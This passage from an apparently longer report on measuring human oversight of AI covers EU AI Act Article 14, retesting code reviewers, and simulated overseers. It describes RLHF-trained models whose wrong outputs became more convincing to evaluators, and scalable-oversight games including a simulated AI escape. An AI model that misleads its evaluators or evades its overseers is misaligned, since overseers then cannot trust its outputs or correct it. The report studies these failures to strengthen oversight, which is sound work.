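If none of this is enough, reviewers shouldn't be able to approve the change on their own. The company could have its programmers write the code themselves, or let the agent's version run only where its effects can be undone. A formal proof that the code meets its specification could replace part of the review, if somebody checks the specification. Asking reviewers to be especially careful is easier than any of these, but the change stays outside the safe operating region unless a trial shows that the instruction raises the detection rate enough.

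### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems without specifying how many errors overseers must catch. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

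These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code-review company's agent would come under Article 14 only if its use counted as high-risk.

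When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate. Verifying separately should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake because they see the same faces. If the software proposes a stranger who looks very like the wanted person, the chance that both reviewers accept the false match may be far higher than multiplying their error rates suggests.

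Technical standards could make "effectively" more precise. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a draft standard on human oversight as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A single detection rate for every sector would make little sense, because p and r differ so much between sectors, but a standard could require companies to state both and show how they measured detection.

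*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether overseers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or the company could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they detect and override wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work. Experiments test whether it works, but they require specialist skills, the results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

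That trigger would miss the most worrying cases, because overseers can clearly pass a checklist and still miss most errors. The physicians described earlier had completed 20 hours of training in AI and still reasoned worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The required detection rate would be a better trigger. If a bank's AI system gets 1.2% of credit decisions wrong and the bank may accept 1%, its staff need to catch only 17% of the errors, and a checklist may be enough. If the system gets 20% wrong, they need to catch 95%, and a checklist can't show whether they do.

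Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The safe operating region would supply one for errors that experts can identify, but not for disputed questions such as whether a decision was fair. A trial also cannot determine r, the share of wrong decisions that may stand, because that is a judgement about acceptable harm. The people who bear the harm may want a lower figure than the company does.

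The Air Force's bulletin offers a possible compromise between using checklists and requiring everyone to run trials. Specialists agreed on its crack sizes based on past studies and their own experience, and they meet every year to update them. An engineer who meets the listed conditions can use those sizes without running a trial, but anyone who wants to assume a smaller size has to show that inspectors can reliably find cracks that small. When inspectors miss a crack of significant size, the Air Force must investigate why, and the findings can change the published sizes.

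A regulator could publish cautious default detection rates for AI oversight in the same way, and require a trial from any company that claims to do better. So far there is little evidence to base these defaults on. If the default for reviewers of AI-written code were 40%, close to what the programmers in the silent-defect experiment achieved, and r were 1%, untested reviewers could approve only kinds of work in which fewer than about 1.7% of changes are faulty.

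## Whether a result carries over to new models and harder tasks

A detection curve measured on one AI model could greatly overstate how many of its successor's errors people will catch. Developers often train models on human approval, and a wrong answer that people overlook earns the same approval as a right one. Training can therefore leave a model making mostly the errors that people miss. Wing inspections don't have this problem, because long cracks in one type of wing don't become harder to see even after inspectors have spent 20 years finding them.

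Suppose the code-review company's agent makes 100 faults that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 30% of the time. Reviewers catch 120 of the 200, or 60%. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, which reduces each kind of fault by the percentage that reviewers caught. That leaves 10 easy faults and 70 hard ones, and the detection rate falls to 38%. The company is still better off, because reviewers now approve 50 faults instead of 80. But if training replaces obvious errors with convincing ones without making the agent more accurate, the company is worse off. With 200 faults in the new proportions, reviewers would approve 125.

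### Training that makes errors more convincing

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build a "reward model" that predicts those ratings, and adjust the original model until its outputs score highly.

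Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

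| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human verdicts on this task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions | Predicted human preferences in general | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

These rates cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the problems can't explain the drop. Laziness can't explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The training barely improved the models' accuracy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the remaining errors misled people far less often.

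A difficulty scale based on how long a task takes would not have shown this change, because the tasks stayed the same. Confirmation time would have reflected it only if the later errors also took experts longer to confirm, which nobody measured. If the later errors took no longer to confirm, the whole detection curve shifted. The log-odds of catching an error fell by about 0.8 for programs and 1.0 for questions. On the company's cur, drops of that size would cut h90 from seven minutes to about four minutes for programs and three and a half for questions.

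Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The model in training saw so little of it that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. Wen's group replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, though their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

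Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. That problem also disappeared with the newer model and short passages, but the model then learned little. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and nobody else appears to have published a repeat. Chandna and colleagues still think the general risk is plausible.

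Their criticism concerns what caused the change in the models and doesn't affect the finding that people missed more errors after the training. So a detection rate can fall by 18 to 24 percentage points between two versions of a model while the tasks and the evaluators' conditions stay the same. How often that happens when developers train a model competently is unknown.

### Three reasons to expect harder errors

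In the AISI paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this worry to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Many developers hope that AI agents will do much of this research and help judge whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

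One reason a result may not carry over to a new model is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the kinds reviewers are worst at catching. A detection study can test this by giving the same reviewers errors from before and after such training, matched for how long they take to confirm. Model developers are best placed to run this study because they have the earlier versions of their models.

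AI errors may also differ from human ones, which could lead reviewers to look in the wrong places. The evidence on code is mixed. In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 8 of 20 developers said that many faults in AI-written code resemble human faults, but almost all of them also recognized bugs specific to AI. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers on human-written and AI-written code. Over 56% of the defects in the human-written Python concerned interfaces between parts of a program, and the AI-written code had a different mix of defects. However, almost half of those interface defects were a single type of warning. Neither study measured what reviewers miss. A trial could measure this by mixing the agent's faults with programmers' faults that take equally long to confirm.

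Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be correlated, because agents share training data and often weights. Suppose ten research papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are unrelated, but at least one in ten if they all depend on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false.

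There is good evidence of shared errors among AI models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges, so nine judges were worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when fewer than one item in the whole set would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so replacing the judges with better ones may not help.

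A detection study can measure whether reviewers miss the same errors, and it should count a mistake the agent repeats in 20 changes as one error. But a study of individual outputs can't show whether people would correctly combine ten sound but related papers. Testing that would require sets of papers whose overall conclusion the experimenters already know to be true or false.

### Retesting, and what it costs

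The company's best protection is to test its reviewers on the current agent's errors. It can run each new version on tasks with hidden tests, keep the programs that fail, and plant the kinds of errors that the tests miss.

It should also report the detection rate for the class of error that people catch least often. In the example at the start of this section, more rounds of training would push the average from 60% to 38%, then 31%, and then closer to 30%, the rate for the hard faults. An average can't be lower than the lowest rate in it, so the average will stay at or above 30% however the mix of errors changes, provided that no new class appears and each class stays as easy to catch as before. Wen's results suggest that the second condition can fail.

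The company must define the error classes before the trial, and the lowest result will probably be partly bad luck. Suppose 15 reviewers check 60 errors, ten in each of six classes, and the true detection rate is 70% in every class. With the variance shares used earlier, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 59%. Testing the lowest class again with new errors would show whether it is really harder.

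New models can arrive every few weeks. If the company reran its £79,200 trial every six weeks, it would spend nearly £700,000 a year, and each of the 15 reviewers would spend a quarter of their working time being tested. A smaller retest with 20 new errors and ten of the original reviewers would take 340 hours and cost £20,400, or about £177,000 a year if run every six weeks.

The smaller retest would have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of about 20 percentage points, roughly the size that Wen and colleagues found. It would often miss a drop of 10 points. The company could pool several retests to look for a slow decline, and errors planted in live work would provide more results between retests.

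Testing is much cheaper when researchers already have a way to check which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours, which would cost £9,000 at the company's rates. They had an answer key for the questions and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, so they did not need experts to prepare the errors.

Reviewers can change along with the model. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people described checking less closely after an AI system had repeatedly done well. The company should therefore include in each retest a few of the old agent's errors that it hasn't used in earlier tests. If reviewers catch fewer of both the old and the new errors, the reviewers have probably changed, but if they catch fewer of only the new ones, the change is probably in the agent's errors.

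Until a retest is finished, the company could halve the confirmation-time limits in its safe operating region. On its curve, halving the time offsets a drop of 1 in the log-odds, which is the size of the drop in the question task. A senior reviewer's limit would then fall from 9.3 minutes to about 4.7. This margin is based on one disputed experiment, but keeping the old limit would mean assuming that nothing has changed.

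### Tasks harder than any in the trial

The company's trial covered errors that take between four and 64 minutes to confirm. Extending its curve to an eight-hour error gives a detection rate of 2%, but no reviewer tried to catch an error that long. If the 2% estimate is wrong, it would do little harm, since the company wouldn't rely on reviewers who catch even 10% of errors.

Extrapolation is more dangerous when the results are good. Suppose that with a new AI assistant, detection falls only from 95% at four minutes to 91% at 64 minutes. Extending the same kind of curve gives 86% at eight hours. But the assistant may work well only on code short enough for it to read at once. Beyond that length, reviewers would have to find errors without its help, and detection could fall to the 2% on the original curve. The trial would show no sign of this drop, because all of its items were short enough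 for the assistant to handle.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". They then gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The chance that the Guard wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

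A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The win rate follows another logistic curve, with the rating gap in place of difficulty.

To make predictions, Engels and colleagues related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise steadily as general ability increases, and level off once models play as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. In a debate game, the judge improved with general ability, but the debaters did not. In a game about finding hidden functions in code, general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards.

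Their main results concern a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed. The success rates were calculated from the fitted lines, without running whole chains. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they were 9.4% in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% in the code game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

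No people played, so the study doesn't measure what share of errors a person would catch at a given gap. Winning a game is also not the same as detecting an error. In the code game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked as required, but those programs were no better at deceiving the Guard. Engels and colleagues add that the hidden functions were often obvious to humans, and that the models were instructed to deceive rather than trained to.

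The study suggests checking whether models' errors get harder for people to catch, because a human overseer's ability doesn't rise with each new model release. The company could plot its retest results at a fixed confirmation time against each agent's general ability. A flat line over three or four agents would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the models' ratings can also stay flat before they start to rise.

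### Filling the gaps with a simulation

Aircraft engineers partly address untested conditions with a method called model-assisted probability of detection, which uses a physical model to calculate the inspection signal that flaws nobody has manufactured would produce. *Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves* (2016) describes the basic procedure, in which the engineer gives each uncertain quantity, such as a crack's shape, a range of likely values and simulates how the signal varies across those ranges.

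The weld trial described earlier used this method to create its X-ray images. If the alloy or the loads on a part change, engineers often need a new study with new specimens, whereas a simulation needs only new inputs, though its results must still match real measurements. Xia and colleagues report one case in which their simulator agreed with measurements on aluminium to within about 2%. In thick steel or nickel, scattered X-rays can make up half of what reaches the detector, so a simulator that models scattering poorly could be inaccurate for those metals.

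Real people viewed the images because the simulator does not predict what inspectors will do. Unexpectedly, inspectors missed far more flaws when they could adjust the grey levels on the screen themselves, and the researchers had to repeat the viewing with fixed settings.

In AI oversight, outputs to review are easy to get, because the agent can produce as many as the company wants. Human reviewers are harder to simulate, because nobody has a theory of them that is as dependable as the physics of X-rays. A simulated overseer would have to replace the reviewers' judgment, which the weld trial left to people.

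An AI model told to act as a reviewer is the obvious candidate for a simulated overseer, but the choice of model matters a great deal. The eight AI reviewers in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* differed widely in how many of the same defects they caught. Wen and colleagues used a simpler rule, which accepted a program if it passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people. But they also trained the model on this rule, and people then missed more errors. A company that builds a good simulated overseer should therefore not use it to train the agent.

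A simulation is most useful for stretching a small human trial. Suppose the simulated overseer checks N errors and people check n of them. If ρ is the correlation between simulated and human catch rates across errors, and s² is how much human catch rates vary between errors, then the uncertainty that comes from sampling errors has a variance of about

s² × ((1 − ρ²) ÷ n + ρ² ÷ N)

If people check 20 errors, the simulation checks 200 and the correlation is 0.7, the trial is as informative as one in which people check 36 errors. If the correlation is 0.3, that number falls to about 22. The company still has to know the truth about all 200, so the method is worthwhile only where errors are easy to prepare. It must also measure the correlation again for each new agent, because the agent's errors may be more convincing to people but just as obvious to the simulation.

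### When nobody can establish the truth

To measure a detection rate, someone has to count the errors that people missed. AISI's research agenda on human error therefore assumes that every output has a quality that can be known in theory, even if nobody can see it straight away. Machine-checked proofs can establish the truth for some mathematics, but for other work neither a computer nor a panel of experts can settle who is right.

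Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is full of such tasks. One is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how a more capable model will behave. Experts may disagree, or they may agree and be wrong. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. If they had labelled a test set, they would probably have marked a paper that denied the aether as faulty, and a reader who accepted it would have been counted as missing an error. Later experiments corrected the physicists, but in alignment the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

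Researchers can still run trials on substitute tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard, or research problems whose solutions were published after the AI model's training data ended and are unknown to the reviewers. Good results on such tasks wouldn't prove that people can judge work on which the truth is unknown, since nobody can place that work on the difficulty scale. Bad results would be more informative, because there is little reason to trust safety researchers to catch errors that nobody can confirm if they miss errors that an expert can confirm in an hour.

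Several proposals would test this ability. In one from Bowkis and colleagues, one team would have an AI agent put errors into a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. The researchers would record which types of error the second team misses and how serious they are. In another, non-experts and AI agents would work through research problems that others have already solved, using different team structures and methods of review. AISI wants trials in which people audit code they have never seen, including searches for real security flaws.

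To produce a detection curve, these trials would also need a measured difficulty for each error and enough sound papers to estimate the rate of false alarms. If a researcher needs a day to review a paper, 60 papers with one error each and 60 sound ones would take about six months. Using 20 papers with three errors each and 20 sound ones would cut this to 40 working days, but a reviewer who finds one error may become suspicious of the rest of the paper.
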